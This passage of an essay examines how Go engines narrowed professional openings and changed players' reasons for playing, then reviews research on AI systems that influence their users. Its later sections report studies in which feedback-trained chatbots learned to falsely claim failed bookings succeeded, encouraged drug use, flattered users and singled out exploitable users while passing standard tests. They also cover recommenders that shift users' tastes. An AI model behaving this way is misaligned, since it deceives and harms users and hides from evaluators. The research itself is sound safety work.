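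Beheim's own data contain a hint of this narrowing. Beheim drew the common sequences of the first seven moves as branching trees. The largest recent family begins with both players on 4-4 points in neighbouring corners. It branched out enormously between 1992 and 2015 and has contracted since engines arrived, perhaps partly because a 3-3 invasion can come very early in such games. Another big family, with the two stones in opposite corners, kept about the same number of continuations. Beheim also found the same spike and return in moves three to five, but that check again measured the speed of change, not variety.

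The best test of the players' reports looks at longer sequences. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked how often professionals used each pattern from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. They used only the first corner where a fight broke out, because stones already on the board affect play in later corners. In the years before the first public engine, the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of the total. Soon afterwards, their share reached 37%. One pattern that almost nobody had played before rose to 18.7%.

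The team also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the shares, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index rose from around 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by the index gives another effective number of patterns, which gives more weight to common patterns than Shannon diversity does. For professionals, this number fell from about 200 to about 20.

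The popularity of a single move could account for much of that fall. Once a player starts a standard corner sequence, several of the replies are nearly forced, so a fashion for one move can make a whole eight-move pattern the most common. The square of 18.7% is 0.035, which is most of the 0.05 if both peaks belong to the same year. But in that case the other three patterns in the top four still make up about 18% together, more than all four leading patterns did before engines, so the narrowing isn't limited to one sequence.

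Concentration was also stronger among the best players. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of professionals started, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. In 2003 the same ten patterns made up only 4% and 2.5%, but other patterns were popular then, so those figures show how new the ten are rather than how much concentration increased. Choi and colleagues think stronger players learn more from an engine because it doesn't explain the moves it recommends, and working out how to follow them up takes skill. Similarly, Hu Yuqing, a leading Chinese amateur, told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that engines are indispensable for strong amateurs but of little use to weaker ones, who memorise moves without knowing the reasons for them.

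These results are consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found over the same years, because their Novelty Index compares whole boards rather than single corners. Beheim's comparison of 50-move openings lists moves by their coordinates, so it counts the same corner pattern as different when it appears in another corner. Both methods can therefore miss repetition when players combine the same corner patterns in different ways.

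### Why players settle on so few patterns

Choi and colleagues conclude that players now put the engine's ratings above their individual characteristics and preferences, at least early in the game. The game records can't show this, because the engine rates the new patterns as better balanced between the two players than the old ones, and a player who believed that rating would have reason enough to switch.

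But a new belief about which moves win doesn't fully explain why so few patterns remain. Early positions often offer many moves of about equal value, so players could choose by taste and lose almost nothing. Preparation may stop them. A professional can study only so many sequences in depth, and one who chooses an unusual move may face replies that only the opponent has studied. If everyone prepares the popular patterns, leaving them becomes riskier. The engine's ratings could then start a convergence that preparation carries further than the ratings alone would.

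Hu says that almost all professionals and strong amateurs now use AI to plan their openings before a match and to review the game afterwards. The late Nie Weiping, one of China's most famous players, had an AI training system installed at his Go school. According to Xinmin Weekly, he encouraged students to use it to break out of fixed ways of thinking, but warned that relying on it too much would make openings alike. Beheim describes a few large communities of players as having acquired a single teacher, whose advice ignores elegance, excitement and mental fatigue because the AI's only objective is to win.

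Choi and colleagues also found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, presumably because they have already thought through the early moves at home. If so, players recall part of the opening that they used to work out at the board, which is a change in how they reason and not only in their style.

### How often players match the engine

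Journalists most often quote the match rate, the share of a player's moves that agree with an engine's recommendation. Kim's feature cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go), in which Shin Jin-seo matched the engine on 37.5% of his moves, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players.

These numbers don't show that players copy the engine. Shin Jin-seo still differed from it on five moves out of eight. Many positions have one obvious move that a strong player would find without help, so the best player in the world should have a high match rate. The match rate also depends on which engine the researchers use and which moves they count.

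Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, compared the moves in 98,525 professional games from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo's recommendations. After 2016, the match rate grew sharply for the first 50 moves but much more slowly for the rest of the game, where they suggest the engine is difficult to imitate.

Matching the engine's moves more often makes games more alike only where positions repeat. Two players who follow the engine from the same early position will make the same move. In the middle game they almost never face the same position, so following the engine would lead them to different moves. Matching the engine late in the game would be evidence of skill or cheating, but it wouldn't make games more alike.

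Players also say that they rely on their own judgement in the middle game. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals have moved closer to engines there in how much tension they keep on the board, but not in simpler habits. Professionals now place stones slightly closer to the previous move, further from the edge and more often in contact with enemy stones than players did before 2016. A mixed group of tournament engines differs from humans in the opposite direction on all three measures. These are group averages, so they can't show whether individual players have become more like one another.

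### Chess and individual style

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, long before AlphaGo, so chess records cover a longer period with strong engines than Go records do. They show no sudden change in first moves. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) found that the most popular first moves shifted only slightly between 1960 and 2015 and tended to stabilize.

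Over a longer span, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that human players' first moves became more varied. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. Over five centuries, three other first moves became popular too. AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it taught itself the game. It started with all 20 legal moves equally likely, and after a million training steps its choices had narrowed to the equivalent of about seven or eight equally likely moves, depending on the training run. That is still a wide choice for a program trained only to win, although its training included some deliberate randomness.

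First moves are an even cruder measure in chess than in Go, because they cover only one decision by one player. They can't show whether grandmasters now follow the same engine-approved lines 15 moves deep, as many in the game fear. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, includes a survey on this concern. 70% of respondents thought that style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess completely, but all agreed that surprise and variability remain crucial in games between humans. These are opinions, not measurements of play, but they suggest a limit on convergence. When everyone prepares the same lines, a player can gain by leaving them, especially if the alternative lowers the win rate by only a fraction of a percentage point.

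Opening records can't show whether Go professionals still have individual styles, because two players can share their first eight moves in a corner and still fight quite differently afterwards. Kim's feature describes Shin Jin-seo as combative but with machinelike poise, and Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, as deft in the most chaotic positions. These are a journalist's impressions, but they should be testable. *PGD* (Gao, 2022), an earlier account of the same collection of Go games, mentions that researchers have built a program that can identify a chess player from a sequence of moves. If a similar program for Go identified today's professionals less accurately than those of 2010, even with the first 50 moves removed, the loss of style would extend well beyond memorised openings.

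## What Go players say the game is for since AI

Almost all the evidence about why professionals play Go comes from what they say about themselves. Even a program that could recognise a player's style from his moves couldn't tell why he plays. Lee Sedol has said more about this than most.

### What Lee Sedol says he lost

Lee's public remarks in March 2016 were about strength, not the purpose of Go. Janjevic (2016), in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, quotes him insisting after the last game that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans." Gizmodo adds that he had felt powerless, had begun to question Go's "classical beliefs" and needed to study more. These doubts were about which moves are good and how well he had played.

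When Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, he said that even if he became number one through frantic effort, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated," meaning AI (CNN, 2019). Gizmodo reports that his dispute with the Korea Baduk Association was a second reason for leaving.

The complaint about art may date from the same time. The journalist and novelist Jang Kang-myoung interviewed 30 current and former professionals and six other Go experts for a book about the years after AlphaGo. Lee Sedol explained his retirement by saying that he had learned Go as something like an art and that this art had collapsed, according to a bookseller's summary of the book, Librairie Coréenne's *The future came first* (2025). He told The New York Times in 2024 that he had stopped enjoying his games, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

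He gave his fullest account in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (연, 2026), an August 2026 interview for a Korean financial newspaper. He said that art has no right answer and shouldn't have one, but that with AI, players were in effect studying from an answer sheet. He had wanted to advance the technique of Go, show others a way forward and inspire people by doing so. In his view, a player who has to understand and follow AI can't do that, so the profession lost its meaning for him.

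Losing rank, losing enjoyment and losing the chance to lead are different, although a champion could easily lose all three at once. Lee does not say in any of these accounts that he came to want something else. He wanted to discover new ways to play, and he left after engines took over most of the discovery. Engines changed what a career in Go could offer him, but his values seem to have stayed the same. The profession's values could still shift if players like him leave and players who are content to study engines stay.

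One episode from Lee Se-dol's memoir is better evidence of what he valued than any remark about art. According to The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee won the fourth game against AlphaGo with a move designed to make the computer miscalculate, which he wouldn't have played against a person. He felt that he had cheated. In the fifth game he didn't try to trick the computer, and he lost. If he remembers this correctly, he gave up a possible second win because he cared how he won. But the story comes from Lee himself, years later, and nobody knows whether the trick would have worked twice.

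By September 2026 he sounded more hopeful. At a public event on AI, covered in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to the distance between heaven and earth. He said he would now need handicap stones against Shin, which he attributed to the enormous progress of AI. He said Go had shown that people improve quickly when they study AI and understand it, and that a player who understands perhaps three of every ten moves an engine suggests can reach the top ranks. He also said that after years of such study, players have begun to play a human kind of Go again.

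Lee seems to believe both what he said in the answer-sheet interview and the optimism he expressed at the event. The two are compatible, because engines can make players stronger while removing his own reason to play. The event was about coexisting with AI and much of the talk concerned business, but the audience probably doesn't explain his optimism. He had given the answer-sheet interview to the same newspaper nine days earlier, as publicity for the same event.

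### Studying a teacher that gives no reasons

Shin Jin-seo, who was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee, talks about engines differently. In Michelle Kim's feature, which Griffin reprinted, he says that before a match he spends most of his waking hours with KataGo, and he compares this to an ascetic practice. He says his game has changed a lot because he has to follow the engine's directions to some extent, but he still tries to work out why it recommends a move. He says having a stronger player around keeps him from arrogance and gives him "a reason to keep improving." He also believes he can play Go that tells a story only a human can tell.

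So the player who studies engines most intensely names at least two purposes besides winning. Lee's purpose was somewhat different, since he wanted to find out how Go should be played. Jang noticed a similar shift. Some professionals told him they would play a human Go that AI can't. According to Librairie Coréenne, when he asked what that was, they mentioned mistakes, facial expressions that give away a player's feelings, and the stories around a game, none of which has much to do with playing well.

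Players' values may have shifted from searching for the best move towards putting on a human contest, or players may only have changed what they mention first. A professional in 2010 may have enjoyed the drama just as much, but with nobody stronger to compare himself with, he could say that he was looking for the best move.

The testimony about reasoning is clearer. Kim Chae-young, who learned Go from her father, also a professional, says in Michelle Kim's feature that she had to abandon everything she had learned because her intuition turned out to be wrong. Learning from the engine is "less about rationally thinking through each move" than about developing a gut feeling. Nam Chi-hyung, who teaches Go studies at Myongji University in South Korea, thinks the best players can imitate the engine's moves, but even they have not worked out the general principles behind them.

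This fits Kissinger's worry about people accepting results without the thought behind them. It probably doesn't describe everyone. A strong amateur who commented on Karlsson's essay recommended watching Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the top rank), who studies an engine's suggestions in depth and compares them with similar positions from his own experience. Intuition was also part of Go long before engines. The change Kim Chae-young describes is from one set of intuitions to another, learned from an engine that she can't ask for reasons.

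Nate Morse shares Lee's image of Go as an answer sheet but draws the opposite conclusion. In his interview with Lantz, he calls this the most toxic way to view the game. He sees a game as an exploration that two players make together, and thinks someone who believes the answers exist somewhere will only get frustrated at not finding them. He thinks top professionals now learn from AI mainly how to be more creative, and that Go culture has mostly improved.

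Morse took up Go after Lee's match, so he has no earlier experience of the game to miss. He is right that engines don't have the answers. He guesses that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, so it can still make mistakes. But those mistakes are hard to exploit for a professional who loses to it every time without a handicap. Although an answer sheet is a poor description of Go, it fairly describes how it feels to study under an engine that much stronger.

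Jang argues that a player who dislikes these changes can't escape them by leaving the engine off, because other people's use of AI changes what that player's values are worth. He therefore rejects the idea that AI is only a tool and that each person can keep his own values whether or not he uses it. His examples concern players' standing. Professionals kept their jobs, but fans now expect a commentator to explain the engine's recommendations instead of giving an opinion, and a player who improves quickly attracts suspicion. The argument works well for authority and pride, which depend on other people, but less well for someone who plays because the problems are beautiful.

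### Who gained access

The authority that older champions once had also made it harder for women to train. For decades, Nam says, serious training meant studying under top male players, and the most competitive practice took place in male circles that women found hard to enter. Now anyone can use an engine to analyse their games. Michelle Kim's feature connects this access with two results. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo, and in 2024 Kim Chae-young, the only woman taking part, won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League.

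Two results by two exceptional players don't show that the gap between men and women has narrowed in general, and better engines may not be the only cause. On the computer-chess forum where towforce posted extracts from the feature, another member objected that chess also has strong engines but no such narrowing. towforce suggested that top-level Go had been less open to women because students traditionally lived in a master's house. If so, engines helped by replacing teaching that women had trouble getting, and their effect should be smaller where teaching was already easier to find.

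Kim Chae-young describes another effect, which ratings wouldn't measure. The top men used to seem invincible to her. When she checked their games with an engine, she found that they made mistakes and that some of their moves weren't brilliant. "AI broke the psychological barrier," she says. She and Lee, who had been one of the masters, are describing much the same event, the end of the masters' authority.

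Morse says an American who wanted answers from enough strong players once had to go to Asia, and even in Korea there are only so many 9-dan professionals to ask. Engines now let him test a theory at home. Some of the professionals in Jang's book welcomed engines for similar reasons, because they had started Go late or had little contact with the best players and could now catch up. But Lee says engines are widening the gaps between professionals, depending on how well each understands the suggestions. Both could be happening, since easier access gives more players a chance to improve but doesn't make them equally good at understanding what the engines suggest.

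### How far to trust the testimony

The players quoted in these articles are not a representative sample of Go players. Reporters go to Lee because he lost the famous match, and a professional who never thought of Go as art is less interesting to interview. Jang chose his subject because he worries about what AI will do to novelists, and a bookseller writing a summary naturally picks out the gloomiest lines.

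Other accounts are more cheerful. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, reports without giving a count that most Go players reacted positively to AlphaGo despite some melancholy, and that the publicity drew new interest to the game. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, read more than 800 posts by players on the Reddit forum r/baduk from 2016 to 2020 and argues that they were never a passive audience. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so players argued over what it meant and wanted the technology enough to help create an open alternative, Leela Zero. But the forum is mostly North American, and people who had given up Go in disgust would have had little reason to post there.

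None of this evidence comes from a survey that asked the same players the same questions before and after 2016. A doctoral student at the University of Oxford, who trained seriously in Korea as a child, is studying the Go community's experiences with AI, but that work also began after the change.

Nostalgia is harder to judge. Lee's idea of Go as an art existed long before his defeat. The radical openings that Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried in 1933 were explained in terms of balance, harmony and the Confucian doctrine of the mean. This gives some support to Kissinger's claim that people once looked for more in Go than victory, but it doesn't show how many ordinary professionals felt that way when they were playing for prize money.

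There is no comparison group either. Many champions stop enjoying competition in their thirties, and Lee was also quarrelling with his association. Comparing his reasons with those given by professionals who retired at 36 in the 1990s would help separate the effect of engines from the effect of age.

### Students who let the engine play

All these players talk about studying with engines between games. The competitive player who criticised the memorisation tests also taught at an online Go school from 2020, and described on the forum LessWrong in 2026 what happened when students had access to engines during games. The school's practice league had no ratings or prizes, so the teachers hadn't expected cheating. Then some students began to play better than their teachers could. In a few games, both sides played the engine's top choices from beginning to end.

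The teacher estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and one in ten used it chronically. These are one person's estimates for one school, based on the games and private confessions. They could be too high, because strong moves can be a student's own, or too low, because an occasional peek leaves little trace.

The students explained that they would start a normal game, get stuck on an annoying move and look at the second monitor, where the engine was usually running anyway. Some said they wanted to protect their image at the school. A few limited themselves to moves that lost no more than a set number of points by the engine's count. The teacher was shocked that they still felt in charge. They said they kept artistic control, could think and improve for themselves, and were using a tool that brought out abilities they already had.

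The teacher doesn't believe them, and compares them to mathematics students who can follow every line of a proof until an exam asks for something they haven't memorised. Engine users are rarely tested this way. The essay describes the school as a small example of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control as AI replaces human participation. The teacher admits that the essay gives an impression based on anecdotes and doesn't prove anything.

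Commenters objected that players have always copied. When a master wins with a new opening, others take it up without understanding it, and beginners look up corner sequences in reference works. Shin and colleagues likewise describe players learning by going over the moves of top professionals and discussing them with one another. Even help during a game has a precedent. One commenter remembered accounts on a Go server, before strong engines, that would suddenly play far above their rank, perhaps because a stronger friend had taken over.

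The objection works well for openings but is weaker for the middle of a live game, where no book covers the position and a stronger friend is seldom present, while the engine is always available. Players can also easily lose the discussion that used to accompany the copying. In reply to one comment, the teacher wrote that the engine couldn't replace the exchange between players at the school, but that people turned to it anyway because it seemed good enough.

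Important online tournaments during the pandemic required players to be on camera, and this seemed to stop almost all cheating, although a determined cheat could easily have got round it. Threats from fair-play committees had achieved little. The teacher's explanation is that players mostly used the engine in a moment of weakness, and wouldn't go to the trouble of planning a way round the camera. But cameras also make being caught more embarrassing, and prestigious events may attract more serious players, so there are other possible explanations for the drop in cheating.

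### Winning as the goal and as the reason to play

Kissinger contrasted people, who played Go for several purposes, with a program that only tries to win. But people playing a serious game of Go also try to win, as they did in 1600. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes a game's *goal*, which players aim at while they play, from their *purpose*, which is why they play. In what he calls achievement play, people play because they want the win or what comes with it. In striving play, they temporarily take on the goal of winning because they want the struggle, much as people who hike up a mountain instead of taking the cable car want more than to be on the summit.

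AlphaGo's objective was to win, which the rules of Go already make every player's goal, so copying that objective does not by itself narrow the game. If AI has narrowed Go, it must have changed why people play or spoiled the struggle to win.

Lee's complaint is mostly about the struggle. During study, engines now find some of the good moves that players once had to find during games. The school's students gave up the struggle for the length of a move or a game, and got little in return because their league had no prizes. A striving player has a reason beyond the rules to keep the engine off, since it would do what he came to do. Yet from their accounts, the students seem to have given in to weakness rather than found a new purpose for playing, much as someone who looks up a crossword answer after 20 minutes still wants to solve crosswords.

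Nguyen's idea of *value capture* comes closest to the change of purpose that Kissinger feared. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified measure of them, usually a number, and starts pursuing that measure instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier but ends up walking late at night just to reach 10,000 steps.

Go had simple measures long before AI, including ranks, titles and prize money, but these mostly graded results. An engine grades every move within seconds, which leaves players less free to trust their own judgment of a move. A player in 1990 could lose a game and still believe that his boldest move had been right, because his rivals could dispute this but not settle it. Now an engine can show that the move lost three points. The students who chose moves by how many points each move lost are the best candidates for value capture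 in the testimony. However, they did it to look competent, which people also wanted before there were engines.

Professionals' reasons for playing are harder to judge. Someone who plays for a living has to take the win rate seriously whatever he cares about, so his study habits don't reveal why he plays. But neither Shin nor Lee sounds as if the win rate has replaced his own values. Shin follows it for most of the day and still talks about telling a story, and Lee wouldn't organise his life around it.

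But if a measure had fully replaced someone's values, they wouldn't miss the old ones or complain about losing them. Interviews are therefore likely to overlook the players who didn't resist. The problem is worse for professionals now in their teens, who have studied with engines since childhood and can't report losing an idea of Go that nobody taught them.

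## Formal models: how pursuing a goal can change the user

A Go engine changes players only as a side effect, because its objective doesn't include them. But a video recommender scored on what viewers click over the next month has an incentive to influence them. Its recommendations can raise its score by changing viewers' tastes, which affect what they click later.

A system has an incentive to influence its user if a causal path runs from its output, through the user's mind, to its score. Researchers can draw such paths as diagrams and use them to identify incentives, a method that *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) credits to Everitt and co-workers. A path doesn't prove that the system will use it, and systems can change people without one. Game engines with no incentive to influence people still changed how professionals open their games. The same program can also acquire an incentive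 later. If a company retrained a Go tutor to maximize how long students kept paying, its score would depend on the students' behavior, even if it recommended the same moves at first.

### Making people easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, imagine a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its users, for instance by driving away the people whose tastes are hardest to guess. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can be harmless or even the algorithm's purpose. For example, a good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen.

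An incentive of this kind can exist without affecting anything. If training rewards a program only for the next click, the incentive is hidden from the program, which never learns that today's recommendation made next month's users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to find out whether a different training method could reveal the incentive to it while the objective stayed the same.

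In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less on the next step and becomes easier to predict. Doing this worsens the program's score now but improves it later.

In the other test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

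| | It cooperated last time | It defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but it lowers the reward on the next move by a full point. The designers want a program that maximizes only its immediate reward, so a program passes the test by defecting. A program able to give up immediate points for later ones would cooperate and fail, because constant cooperation earns 0 a round and constant defection earns −0.5.

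Basic learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. The team then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the programs often failed, especially in large populations. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that happened to cooperate were doing better by the time they were compared, so training kept and copied them. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, failed in three of five runs even without this selection. Because the program usually repeated its last move, cooperation tended to follow cooperation and looked more rewarding than it was.

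So making a system short-sighted is harder than it sounds. A company that tests several versions of an app and keeps the one that retains users longest is doing something similar to population-based training. It could end up with a version that changes its users even if no version was built to optimize for anything beyond the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and those who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further, and the readership narrowed more quickly towards a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, perhaps because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit it. The simulation shows that a training method can increase such change,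 but it provides little evidence of how changeable real readers are, because the researchers programmed the simulated readers to change.

They tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates programs through separate copies of the environment so that no program stays to benefit from its own investments. It brought failures in the two simple tests close to normal levels, but it didn't work for the news recommender.

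This case is a borderline example of an intended goal. The designers wanted accurate predictions and got them, but they hadn't specified how the system should achieve them, and they would have objected to its method if they had noticed. AlphaGo's designers, by contrast, did not object to how it won.

### When the user's preferences are part of the problem

Most AI training assumes that one fixed reward function describes what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the user has a cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the user from one θ to another. The same recommendation can therefore be good or bad depending on which state's reward function is used to judge it.

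A small example shows what follows. Suppose that content A is worth 1 to the user each time. Content B is worth 0 the first time, but seeing it changes the user, who from then on values B at 3. A system has five steps and shows the same thing throughout:

| Whose preferences count | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones at each step | 5 | 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| The original ones | 5 | 0 |
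| The final ones | 5 | 15 |

A user who has seen only A keeps the preferences he started with. A system that looks one step ahead chooses A, because 1 is more than 0. A system that looks two steps ahead chooses B, because B then totals 3 and A totals 2. To make this choice, the system only has to add up the user's satisfaction correctly, and it needs no concept of persuasion.

Whether the change is good depends on facts that the table leaves out. If A is the pop music the user already likes and B is opera, he may be grateful that the system persisted. If B is conspiracy videos, the numbers are the same, but the change would appall his friends and would have appalled him beforehand. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob at first rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction,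 as he rates it at the time, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. When they apply the same mathematics to a different subject, the influence can look desirable. They conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be found from the formal structure alone.

They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The middle column applies each objective to the example above, assuming that the user would not have changed without the system, that seeing nothing is worth 0 to him, and that he never comes to dislike A.

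| What the system maximises | Choice | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences at each step | B | Pays for changing people into users who are easier to please |
| Final preferences | B | The original user's objections count for nothing |
| Original preferences | A | Can lock people into what they first wanted |
| Preferences the user would have had without the system | A | Can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
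| Current preferences, with any effect on their development forbidden | A | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Current preferences at the next step only | A | Misses harm that comes later |
| One set of preferences that the designers declare correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Only what every possible version of the user rates at least as good as nothing | A or B | Often permits only doing nothing |

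Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come close to judging each step by the user's preferences at that time. Carroll and colleagues analyse this objective in a simple case with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. They prove that the objective favours changing the user if the system plans far enough ahead and the changed user can be more satisfied, on average, than the original user ever could be. Standard chatbot training resembles judging by the user's final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

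An assistant that serves a user's original preferences can still influence the user, although using those preferences seems like the cautious choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant serving that wish encourages him until he succeeds. By then he hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original preferences favor it.

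A recommender that looks only one step ahead will instead always choose clickbait, which gets the next click but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening a system's horizon therefore removes some kinds of influence and encourages others.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. In the example, always showing B passes because the original user is indifferent to B. If he had valued B at −1 instead of 0, always showing it would fail, however much he came to love it later. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

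All of this assumes that the designers know every version of the user and exactly how each action changes the user. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives conflict even with perfect knowledge. They are right about the conflict, but they built their examples to make objectives fail, so the examples can't show how often the failures would matter in a real product. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that AI assistants can do the same.

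### A recommender that learns to move its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier simulation with the same disagreement between objectives, in which the system learned its own strategy. The simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. All the users began near 130 degrees, and their choices were more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over ten steps. The team scored both by the users' current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

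| Scored by | Immediate engagement | Total engagement | Total engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got more engagement by moving users to a part of the circle where they were easier to satisfy. What it showed them had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less.

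The right-hand column comes from a third recommender, which was also trained to please users as they had been and as they would have become with random recommendations. Its good results on those two measures are expected, since they were part of its objective. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% of what the recommender without the penalty achieved, and a company might not give that up voluntarily.

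The method could in principle work outside a simulation. The team trained a model of the users on records of what they had seen and chosen, without access to their real tastes, and it still correctly ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty. But the simulated users followed an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have, and real viewers' tastes may be harder to change. The researchers also say they chose the set-up so that a recommender would act on its incentive.

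### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training a model on them puts the user's reaction directly into the objective. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users and supply the ratings. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, the team trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

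Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations modelled on therapy, some users wanted to return to drugs or violence and rated the chatbot highly when it supported this, so it learned to encourage them. In another task, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the user wanted to travel. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

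The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

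This chatbot mostly exploited wishes that the simulated users already had, rather than giving them new ones. One task comes closer to changing the user. People who were undecided about something, such as trying a cigarette, asked for advice, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and it lasts only two turns, which is too short for a change of values. They also tried training over as many as ten turns and saw little additional harm, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence against the prediction that planning further ahead makes changing people more worthwhile.

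El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extend this line of work to language models that compete for audiences. In a more direct follow-up, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers in 2023. They trained new models on those ratings and had the participants compare them blind with other models. Participants preferred the models trained on the ratings, which were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63.

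With conversation length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant's rating being 2.25 points higher out of 100, and each extra point for specific, tailored answers with a rating 4.88 points higher. Training on feedback from real users had made the answers more specific as well as more sycophantic, so it also improved the models in a useful way. The shifts look modest compared with those in the simulations.

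Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. In the human conversations, if either side was more sycophantic in one turn, the other tended to be slightly more sycophantic in the next. With simulated users, the chatbot instead became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to show that a chatbot can learn to exploit ratings, but they are a poor guide to how people and chatbots influence each other over a conversation.

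### When the system also learns from its users

A chatbot can influence its users and then be trained on what they write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this loop could lock a population into its existing beliefs. Models learn what people think, repeat it to them with added authority, and then learn it again from people who are now more confident.

In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines all the users' opinions and sends everyone the result, which the users combine with their own measurements. The users mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes their opinions. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI treats their extra confidence as new information.

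Two weights determine what happens. λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user's opinion, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI's. One unit of confidence in the AI's answer adds λ₂ to the confidence of every user, and each of them passes a share λ₁ of that back. A full round trip therefore multiplies it by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. The errors in the earliest measurements never average out, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 for the group to settle on a wrong number.

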